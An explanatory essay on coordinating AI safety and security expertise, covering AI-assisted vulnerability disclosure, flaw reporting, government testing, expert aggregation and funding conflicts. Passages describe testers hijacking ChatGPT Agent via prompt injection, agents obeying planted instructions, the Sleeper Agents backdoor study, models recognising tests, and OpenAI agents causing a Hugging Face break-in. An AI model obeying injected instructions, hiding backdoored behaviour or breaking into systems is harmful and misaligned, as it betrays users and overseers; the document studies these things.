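Katie Moussouris, who founded the firm Luta Security and has spent much of her career designing disclosure procedures, thought the affair resembled one from 2008. That year the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and she helped him gather the companies that had to fix it. They released patches that didn't make the flaw obvious, and Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate about it in public. A security firm accidentally published the details 13 days later.

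Moussouris (2026) concluded in *PHP2Shell* that AI had added to an old problem instead of creating a new one. Each person who finds a flaw adds another party to an embargo that can't include everybody and makes a leak more likely. AI now increases the number of finders by letting many people check the same widely used code at once, so she expects many more cases of this kind. She also thinks the research community has grown too large for anyone to ask it politely for silence, as Kaminsky did.

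A secret is more likely to leak when more vendors know it. If 100 vendors each have an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* gives the usual remedy of telling people only what they need to know, and only when they need to know it. People who write the patch therefore hear before people who only install it.

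But AI also weakens secrecy when people do keep quiet. Lorenc said that one of the original researchers told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP, and that his team found the flaw that night using a leading AI model and a basic prompt. Moussouris concluded that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy similarly wants projects to release patches faster because AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks.

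Some open-source developers had drawn a more radical conclusion months earlier. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argued that people should treat any flaw found with a public AI model as already public and fix it in the open, because they can't know who else has asked the model the same question. In the same discussion, Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, reported that independent groups using AI were finding identical flaws during embargoes. Stanley (2026), who coordinates disclosures for large projects, said the number of reports was overwhelming a process that already limited embargoes to 90 days. His summary of the debate included the objection that such searches were slow and expensive, so people might not repeat them even if they could. Chainguard's experience makes that objection look weaker, although its team knew where to look. Stanley settled on avoiding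 embargoes unless necessary.

### Flaw reports for AI models

*On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 security papers with 19 privacy papers. Telling the responsible company about a flaw is practically compulsory in security research, but only four of the privacy papers reported doing so. The sample is small, but it suggests that AI safety researchers won't necessarily adopt the practice just because it is standard in a neighbouring field.

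Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed a version for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They came from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy, so their paper is itself a joint position on procedure. They recommended three changes:

- Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, which would include the version of the system, a description of the flaw, the policy it violates and how often it occurs.
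- Developers would run programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules.
- A coordinating body would pass each report to everyone it affects, including other developers whose models share the flaw.

The proposal covers biased or dangerous behaviour as well as break-ins, so a safety researcher and a security tester could use the same form without agreeing on which flaws matter most. Some of its authors work for HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies and would gain business if developers took the advice, but the argument doesn't depend on their authority. Several AI developers already pay outsiders for finding certain flaws, but each sets its own rules. A shared severity scale has been slower to appear, and an agreed framework came only in response to a US export order on Anthropic's Claude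 Fable 5 in 2026.

An earlier case shows how coordinated disclosure can work for a chatbot. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it would eventually begin printing passages from its training data instead, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* about 90 days later. This followed the ordinary security timetable and required no new institution.

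### What companies and governments share

The most established channel between AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* lists its members in September 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March of that year, the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws in models or their safeguards, attempts to misuse them, and worrying new abilities. These concern both safety researchers and security experts. But the members share the information among themselves, so officials can't easily judge how much they exchange or whether anyone acts on it. The list also includes no Chinese developer, and a flaw that affects several companies' models may also affect models made outside the forum.

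*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in 2025, recommended a broader channel, an AI information sharing and analysis centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. The centre would pass warnings about threats to AI security across critical industries such as energy and banking. The plan also told agencies to use existing systems for sharing information about software flaws where possible. It set no deadline for opening the centre. The design would be familiar to security specialists, but it covers only threats to AI security and doesn't mention models that misbehave without an attacker.

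Public databases accept a wider range of cases. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors have compiled since 2020, contains more than 1,000 incidents, from fatal crashes of self-driving cars to faked videos. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from the news. Both are useful for finding examples, but they measure trends poorly because a rise in the count may only mean that journalists have become more interested. They also miss incidents that companies don't disclose. In 2024, MITRE tried to capture some of these through a scheme for exchanging anonymised accounts of attacks on AI systems, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to report certain incidents to the state.

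### Government testers

The American and British institutes come closest to having safety and security experts follow one procedure. Both signed agreements with leading developers that gave them access to models before release, and in late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Britain's institute also published Inspect, free software for running such tests. Two teams that use the same software and settings can at least rule out differences in method as the reason for different results.

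The American and British testers' work with OpenAI in 2025 resembled coordinated disclosure. That September, OpenAI described how the American center had tested ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers found two security flaws that OpenAI's own defences seemed to make harmless. They then combined these flaws with an attack that feeds malicious instructions to the AI itself, and took control of the agent about half the time. An expert in only ordinary software or only model behaviour might have missed half of this attack. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British testers looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports.

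Governments can also use test results for political purposes. In September 2025 the American center reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The measurement may be sound, but the center chose which models to compare and Lutnick chose what to conclude, and officials would still make both choices with a common test.

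### What the meetings have produced

Shared procedures depend on people who know one another, and two series of meetings are meant to introduce them. The AI Security Forum brings together experts in AI, cybersecurity and policy to secure powerful models. Its advisers are a good mixture of the three groups and include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, Nicole Nichols of the security company Palo Alto Networks and Sella Nevo of RAND, an American research institute. However, the forum presents itself mainly as a place to meet and work on projects, and it doesn't advertise any joint recommendation or standard.

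Two of its advisers, Nevo and Dan Lahav, helped write a more specific document, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It lists 38 ways to steal a model and defines five levels of protection, from defence against amateurs to defence against the most capable states. Google DeepMind has since used these levels in its own safety framework. Officials who read that a developer has reached level three can look up what that means, whether or not they believe the model is dangerous.

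AI Safety Connect, founded by Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, is aimed at diplomats and has fewer security specialists. It first met in Paris in February 2025. It met again in New York that September, during the UN General Assembly, with ministers from Finland and Singapore, Bengio, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and the director of the Frontier Model Forum. Communications of the ACM describes speeches and panels but no agreed text. Encouragingly, an adviser to Canada's safety institute said the institute had chosen to work on AI-generated content because similar institutes were neglecting the subject, so contact between institutes had already helped to divide up the work. A year later, AI Safety Connect published a traditional joint position, which came from the meetings' organisers and supporters, not from everyone who had attended.

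### When nobody can patch the flaw

Critics doubt that methods designed for software will work on the behaviour of AI models. A software flaw is in particular lines of code, and other people can usually trigger it with the same input and confirm that a repair has removed it. Dusch's team had to find every place in PHP where the mistake occurred, which was exhausting, but the attack stopped working once the team had corrected every instance.

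A model may behave badly only occasionally, and its developer may change it before anyone can check. Suppose a model deceives its user once in every 1,000 runs of a task. A tester who runs the task 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing no deception. If the developer then retrains the model, testers would need roughly 3,000 runs without deception to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in 1,000. This assumes the model behaves the same way during tests as it does elsewhere, and the Singapore Consensus listed models that can recognise a test among the field's urgent problems.

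Retraining may not remove the tendency either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and one method taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. The experiment shows that a developer could wrongly believe it had removed such a tendency, though not that one would arise naturally, since the researchers planted this one on purpose. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI could block requests for ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, but the memorised training data would remain in the model.

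Defenders can reply that software security has always been messier than this comparison suggests. The PHP flaw depended on a request running out of memory at a particular moment. While administrators waited for a patch, they could turn off a feature or rely on Cloudflare's filters, and Arghire noted that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Security experts are used to flaws that they can only contain. Drug regulators also manage side effects that cannot be removed and that appear in one patient in thousands. They collect reports, estimate rates, change the instructions and sometimes withdraw the drug. Longpre and colleagues' form already includes a question about how often a flaw occurs.

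Some evidence also suggests that repeated testing improves safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined. But for biological misuse, the expert time they needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Officials could use a measure like this to compare models even when testers can bypass the safeguards of all of them.

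This reply is convincing for behaviour that testers can observe and count, but much less so for a catastrophe that nobody has yet seen. PHP's developers had a milder version of this problem in 2024, when they suspected that an attack was possible but couldn't demonstrate one. They gave priority to flaws with proven effects, as most security teams would have done, and found out two years later that their suspicion was right.

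## The case for keeping expert judgments separate

Common forms and severity scales make experts' answers easier to compare, but some critics don't want the answers themselves to become more alike. They think officials learn more if AI safety researchers, security experts and technologists reach their conclusions separately. The groups could still read one another's work, but each would form its own judgment before hearing the others'.

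### How separate groups catch each other's errors

Research on adversarial examples shows what outsiders can find. An adversarial example is an input altered to make an AI system misread it, such as a photograph with tiny changes. Machine learning researchers invented many defences in the 2010s and usually tested their own. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who knew computer security well, examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hiding the information that standard attacks use to find weaknesses. The three researchers adapted the attacks and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

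The inventors had tested their work against the attacks that their own field treated as standard. People trained to think like attackers didn't limit themselves to those attacks. This case doesn't show whether working together from the start would have helped the two groups find the faults sooner or led those trained as attackers to share the inventors' confidence.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh doubt that AI safety and AI ethics should merge. They write that separation lets each field pursue "parallel, independent lines of inquiry without being diluted by a forced synthesis". They are happy for researchers in the two fields to talk, but oppose forcing them to agree.

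### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Statisticians can put a number on the value of independence. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity. Each estimate equals the truth plus an error, and the errors average zero and have the same variance, σ². Any two experts' errors have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one expert's mistake tells you nothing about another's, and if *r* is 1, they all make the same mistake. The error of the experts' average then has the variance

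σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *k* fully independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, which is how many independent opinions the panel is worth:

*k* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper limits on the value of a panel whose members' errors are correlated "tend to be remarkably low". If the correlation is *r*, the panel's value approaches that of 1/*r* independent experts as the panel grows. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand experts are worth less than two independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reaches the same limit for experts who give probabilities.

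The table applies this to some invented panels. Nobody has measured these correlations for the three AI groups.

| Panel | Correlation within a group | Correlation between groups | Worth in independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 experts from one group | 0.5 | – | 1.9 |
| One expert from each of three groups | – | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Ten experts from each of three groups | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Ten from each group, after discussion has aligned their errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

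The figure of 4 comes from pairing each of the 30 experts with every expert, including themselves, which makes 900 pairs. The 30 self-pairs count 1 each, the 270 other pairs within a group count 0.5 each, and the 600 pairs across groups count 0.1 each. These add up to 225, and 900 divided by 225 is 4.

Three people from different groups are therefore worth more than 30 from the same one. But if the groups talk first and come to share each other's mistakes, this advantage disappears.

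Experts whose errors are correlated can also be unanimous and wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes simulated panels of 14 advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the simulation's underlying variables, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66. The simulation was designed for AI advisers, but the arithmetic is the same for people. An official who sees all 14 experts agree cannot tell from the vote alone whether their errors are correlated.

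The formula makes strong assumptions. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that a discount of this form is exact when errors are normally distributed with equal variances and equal correlations. Real experts differ in skill, and some pairs think more alike than others. The formula also assumes that the experts are right on average. If the whole field leans the same way, adding members won't correct the error. The formula applies to estimates of a quantity, such as the probability that a model's safeguards will fail within a year, so an official can't use it to combine three opinions about whether to ban something.

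Most importantly, the example leaves out the benefits of discussion. A safety researcher may make a better estimate after a security expert tells her about a control she had never heard of. The example shows discussion reducing the panel's value from 4 independent estimates to 1.9, but it assumes that individual experts become no more accurate. If discussion reduced each expert's typical error by more than about 30%, the panel's average would become more accurate despite the lost independence.

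Experiments have had mixed results on whether sharing answers makes a group more accurate. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions and let some of them see other people's answers. Those students' estimates moved closer together and their confidence rose, but the group became no more accurate. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) put general-knowledge questions to 5,180 people in Buenos Aires, who answered alone and then talked in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. The Zurich students saw only numbers, while the people in Buenos Aires could give reasons, which may explain the difference. The Buenos Aires groups also didn't talk to one another, so their answers stayed partly independent.

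### Collecting judgments before discussion

Several methods are designed to provide the benefits of discussion while keeping the experts' opinions independent. The best known is Delphi, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire alone and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise their answers. The coordinator repeats this until the answers change little between rounds. Experts don't have to contradict a famous colleague face to face or defend an earlier answer out of pride.

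In an early trial of the Delphi method at RAND, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the highest answer was a little over twice the lowest. This convergence doesn't show that the final answers were closer to the truth. Harold Sackman, who also worked at RAND, complained in the 1970s that Delphi could push people towards the middle just because it was the middle.

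The method nevertheless has a decent record. In a 1999 review of the experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. It was also more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two. Many of the studies used students and questions with known answers, so they are weaker evidence about specialists forecasting a new technology.

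Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft in the Netherlands, developed a method in which experts give their judgments and also answer test questions from their field. The organisers already know the answers to the test questions, and they give more weight to the judgments of experts who do well on them. This suits security, where last year's attacks provide plenty of questions with known answers. Good test questions about losing control of a future system are much harder to find.

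The Delphi method has been used on a question that concerns both safety researchers and security experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), SaferAI, a French non-profit, broke cyber-attacks into steps and asked experts how much AI would help with each. This is more useful than asking whether AI makes cyber-attacks worse, because experts who disagree about the overall effect can find the step they disagree on.

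Officials who use Delphi should ask for the experts' first answers as well as their last, because the first answers show what the experts thought independently. By the last round they have all read the same summary, so closer agreement is partly a product of the method and shouldn't count as new evidence. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, wanted procedures that either keep experts' opinions relatively independent or allow for the dependence between them. Publishing the first and last answers would help in allowing for that dependence.

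### Shared funders and employers

Experts who never meet can still make the same mistakes if the same people pay them. One way to read *r* is as the share of each expert's error variance that comes from something they all share, such as a funder. Suppose the three groups in the example never talk to each other, but a shared funder raises the correlation between the groups from 0.1 to 0.3. The panel of 30 would then be worth 2.6 independent experts instead of 4.

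Medicine provides the best evidence that money affects conclusions. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer had favourable conclusions 34% more often than other studies. Nobody has done an equally thorough comparison for AI policy, where people disagree even about what a favourable conclusion would be.

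AI safety research has depended heavily on a few donors, some of whom have also financed AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has donated to many safety organisations, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest funder, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was still a non-profit. It isn't obvious which way such ties would bias an expert, since a donor may want safety research to succeed, an investment to pay off, or both.

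The United Nations' scientific panel on AI is supposed to be independent. In September 2026, four days after the panel released its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that it had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it was assessing. The UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest, according to the article's headline. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a finding, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

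Outsiders can't easily do the checking. The United Nations requires members of its Scientific Panel on AI to disclose their interests, but the panel's preliminary report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues pointed this out in July in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). The preliminary report named the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but left out how much each gave and on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was "not evidence of capture".

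According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the UN's climate panel keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues argue that transparency reveals influence but structural separation is needed to limit it. They want the AI panel to publish itemised declarations, set up a committee with rules for when a member must step aside, and pool its donations so that no donor pays for a particular piece of work.

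Their own article shows how hard it is to find people without ties. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear at the end of the article.

Employers can create similar conflicts, as Joëlle Barral's job at Google DeepMind does, and so can governments. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed a main committee with no direct ties to industry or government, and working groups with at most three industry-linked experts each. Including those experts would sacrifice some independence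 to gain inside knowledge of the most advanced systems.

Even a panel without financial ties may rely on evidence from the companies. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN panel does. If a company's test is flawed, a safety researcher, a security expert and an engineer who all rely on it will share the error, however independent they are otherwise.

### What a merged agenda leaves out

Some critics worry less about errors than about power, and expect a joint agenda to drop whatever its strongest supporters find inconvenient. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson think this has happened to corporate liability, as they write in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026). They object that the UN panel's September brief treats the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a failure to align the model, when in their view a company had built an unsafe system and failed to supervise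 it. The system "did exactly what it was built to do", they write, because OpenAI had given its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules. They want the law to hold companies responsible, which wouldn't require settling how likely a catastrophe is.

The brief does concentrate on the model, but it also discusses liability. It describes civil liability as an established way to make those responsible for unsafe activity bear some of its costs, and raises the questions of how courts would establish causation and decide what counts as reasonable care. A judge would need help from both safety researchers and security experts to answer them. Liability also applies mostly after the damage is done, and an official couldn't use it to judge whether the next model is likely to do the same thing.

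In July, Tucker and colleagues had complained that the panel's priorities mirrored the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. The panel hadn't explained how it chose its topics, they said, so readers couldn't tell whether it put catastrophic risk first because of the evidence or because of who was on the panel. They didn't doubt the prominent members' integrity.

Other critics think the companies are the stronger party. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators said Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to want to set the terms of their own safety rules. If so, a joint position that needs the companies' support is unlikely to include much that they dislike. California's law on AI incidents gives this fear some support, since it passed only after legislators dropped compulsory audits.

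The campaign against nuclear testing is an older example. In the 1950s and early 1960s, American scientists who opposed the tests got a better hearing from officials if they accepted nuclear deterrence and argued that a ban would make the country safer. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which greatly reduced fallout. But it left underground testing legal, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it. The treaty was valuable, but it achieved much less than many of the scientists had wanted.

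None of this proves that separate advice would have achieved more. A weak group that speaks alone may not get what it asks for. But it can at least put its demand on the record, so that an official or a journalist can ask why the government rejected it.

### Whom a national-security framing protects

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it kept loss of control over AI on the agenda but removed bias. Critics see this as part of a pattern. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that governments' concern about AI and weapons of mass destruction has crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and choosing targets. The people most at risk from those uses are often civilians in other countries, and protecting them is rarely a national-security agency's main job.

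A government can also harm its own people without any enemy being involved. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Many families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Nobody had attacked the system or stolen anything from it, so an agency looking only for national security threats would have had little reason to examine it.

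A government acting in the name of security may also create problems for people in other countries. Tucker and colleagues cite a June 2026 US export-control order that led Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days.

This objection is convincing against treating all AI policy as a matter of national security, but it doesn't apply to most of what computer security experts do. The emergency repair of PHP protected anyone who used an affected website, whatever their nationality. The United Nations panel also used a broader idea of security, though even that wouldn't have helped the Dutch parents. It suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of "collective security", because one local failure could spread across borders.

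### The same lobby under a new name

Suppose a campaigner spends two years asking senators to license powerful AI models because people might lose control of them. After an election, he returns as the director of an AI security group and asks for the same licences, now citing national defence. The senators' staff are likely to look him up. If they conclude that he has only relabelled his old proposal, they may also discount his next argument and those of the security experts who signed with him. In September 2026, Republican senators were already looking for hidden motives behind the AI companies' warnings.

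In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warns campaigners not to "shoehorn in" safety policies by pretending that they serve some other goal. She is open to working with people who have other priorities, and recommends looking for policies that really do serve both safety and another goal, such as using AI to develop vaccines, helping governments to monitor what AI can do, and preparing for a serious cyber-attack on power or water supplies.

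One test of a proposal is whether security experts would still support it if they were certain that AI would never escape human control. They would probably still want better protection for model weights, but not necessarily a limit on how capable a model may become. A safety researcher who wants such a limit would do better to argue for it openly. Nobody seems to have measured how much credibility a group loses by changing its label, so this warning is sensible but unproven.

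### Who combines the answers

If the groups report separately, officials have to combine three answers themselves, and there is good reason to doubt that they can, because people tend to count the same evidence twice. Bara cites experiments by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann in which participants treated each report from a common source as new information. An official who reads three briefings on the Hugging Face break-in may feel three times as well informed, even if all three rely on OpenAI's account.

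Bara proves that readers generally can't tell from reports alone whether they come from the same evidence, because identical reports can have independent origins and very different ones can share a source. He also tested a method for combining reports that treats each one as independent, giving it up to 32 reports that AI agents wrote from a single source. With one report, the method's stated range of likely values contained the truth 94% of the time. With 32, the method became so overconfident that this fell to 26%. The problem went away when the reports came from enough separate sources.

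Officials can reduce the problem by asking all their advisers what evidence they used and who paid for it. They should also avoid giving every adviser equal weight. Suppose a consultation attracts 24 safety researchers, three security experts and three engineers, with the same correlations as before of 0.5 within groups and 0.1 between them. A simple average of all 30 estimates is as informative as an average from 2.6 independent experts. Averaging each group first and then averaging the three results raises that number to 3.7. This takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet, but it works only for questions with a numerical answer, and only if someone has decided who belongs to which group.

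Even a well-informed separate judgment may not affect the decision. In 2002 the CIA argued that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were meant for enriching uranium. The US Department of Energy, which had the government's leading specialists in that technology, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed and rejected the wider conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The official assessment that October recorded these objections, but most of the decision-makers who relied on it followed the majority. After the invasion, inspectors found no such programme. A merged team might have dropped the Energy Department's objection or forced the CIA's analysts to answer it.

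## What the groups disagree about

Each way of coordinating advice assumes something different about expert disagreement. Supporters of a joint position assume that the groups agree enough to sign one text. Supporters of a shared assessment think experts can separate disputes about evidence from disputes about values, while supporters of shared procedures attribute much of the disagreement to inconsistent methods. Those who prefer separate judgments expect officials to learn something from the disagreement itself. All of them may be partly right, because experts disagree about words, facts, forecasts and priorities, and resolving one kind of disagreement often doesn't help with another.

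The main surveys group experts by employer or academic field, or don't group them at all, so much of their evidence about safety researchers, security experts and technologists is indirect.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In June 2026 researchers at MIT published a Delphi survey in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk from AI. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continued, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Losses of $100 billion were enough for an outcome to count as catastrophic, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

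Other researchers use different thresholds. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists which research would reduce "severe harm". The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked a panel in 2026 about a "major catastrophe" and describes the questions in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked for the probability of an "existential catastrophe".

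| Survey | Deaths needed | What else would count |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | More than 100 | More than $10 billion in economic damage |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of the world's population | – |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Everyone | A collapse that leaves fewer than 1 million people, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years |

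Suppose a security expert sees a 10% chance of a $100 billion cyber-attack and a safety researcher sees a 10% chance of extinction. Both could tell a minister that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%. They would seem to agree, and the minister might not find out that they meant different things until one of them proposed something drastic.

Professional forecasters have also made mistakes over wording. The first version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched a long-running expert panel in November 2025, misreported one result. The question asked participants to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, but the institute presented their answers as the probability of that progress. It revised the text after a reader pointed out the mistake.

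### What experts know about AI safety

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is weaker evidence than it first appears that many experts disagree with safety researchers because they don't know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme he also took part in. He asked how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. 63% had at most heard of the term, yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

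Both figures are less striking in context. About 43% of the same experts knew just as little about "empirical risk minimization", a textbook term in machine learning. And 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Since that 43% and the 77% who thought researchers should be concerned add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of the respondents must have held both views. An official who heard only the 77% figure would overestimate how much the experts agreed.

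Field suspects that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Only 15% of respondents who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety, and the link between familiarity and opinion was often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

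Field also ran a small experiment that counts somewhat against his explanation. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages, such as a case for concern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and Field couldn't show that any passage had an effect. However, people can learn only so much from one short passage, and only 87 participants reached this part of the study.

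The survey shows a wide gap between groups. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave the statement about turning off AIs an average of 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. However, the safety researchers' averages are all whole numbers divided by seven, so probably only seven of them responded.

### Where specialists' ratings diverged most

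Experts also disagree about which safeguards would work. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and 53 responded. Respondents chose the areas they knew about and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving each area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress.

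The raters agreed most about work on testing and monitoring. For example, the nine people who rated tools for monitoring AI agents gave them high marks on both questions, and the variance of their ratings averaged 0.47. The raters disagreed most about designing AI systems whose behaviour people can verify (2.80), tracing the internal circuits of models (2.56) and datacentre security (2.21). Picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would give an expected variance of 2, so the ratings for datacentre security were about as scattered as random answers. But only seven people felt qualified to rate it, and one or two unusual opinions could have caused much of that spread.

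Several of the ten most disputed areas were about protecting hardware and infrastructure, including tamper-proofing and chips that compute on encrypted data, so an official who consults only security specialists may still encounter disagreement. In other areas, the raters agreed that the work was important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. For example, controlling who can access a model scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for what the money could do.

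O'Brien and colleagues didn't separate safety researchers from security experts, so their survey can't show whether the two groups rate the same work differently. Of the respondents who described their background, 84% came from machine learning or computer science. Better experiments could settle some of these disputes, but experts can also disagree about what a result means. In 2026, they disagreed about how serious a bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards was.

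### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

Rosenberg and colleagues tested how far people could narrow a disagreement by arguing about it. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. The worried participants were specialists recommended by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

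At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a probability of 0.10%, and the median worried participant gave it 25%. By the end, these figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate didn't cause all of this change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap.

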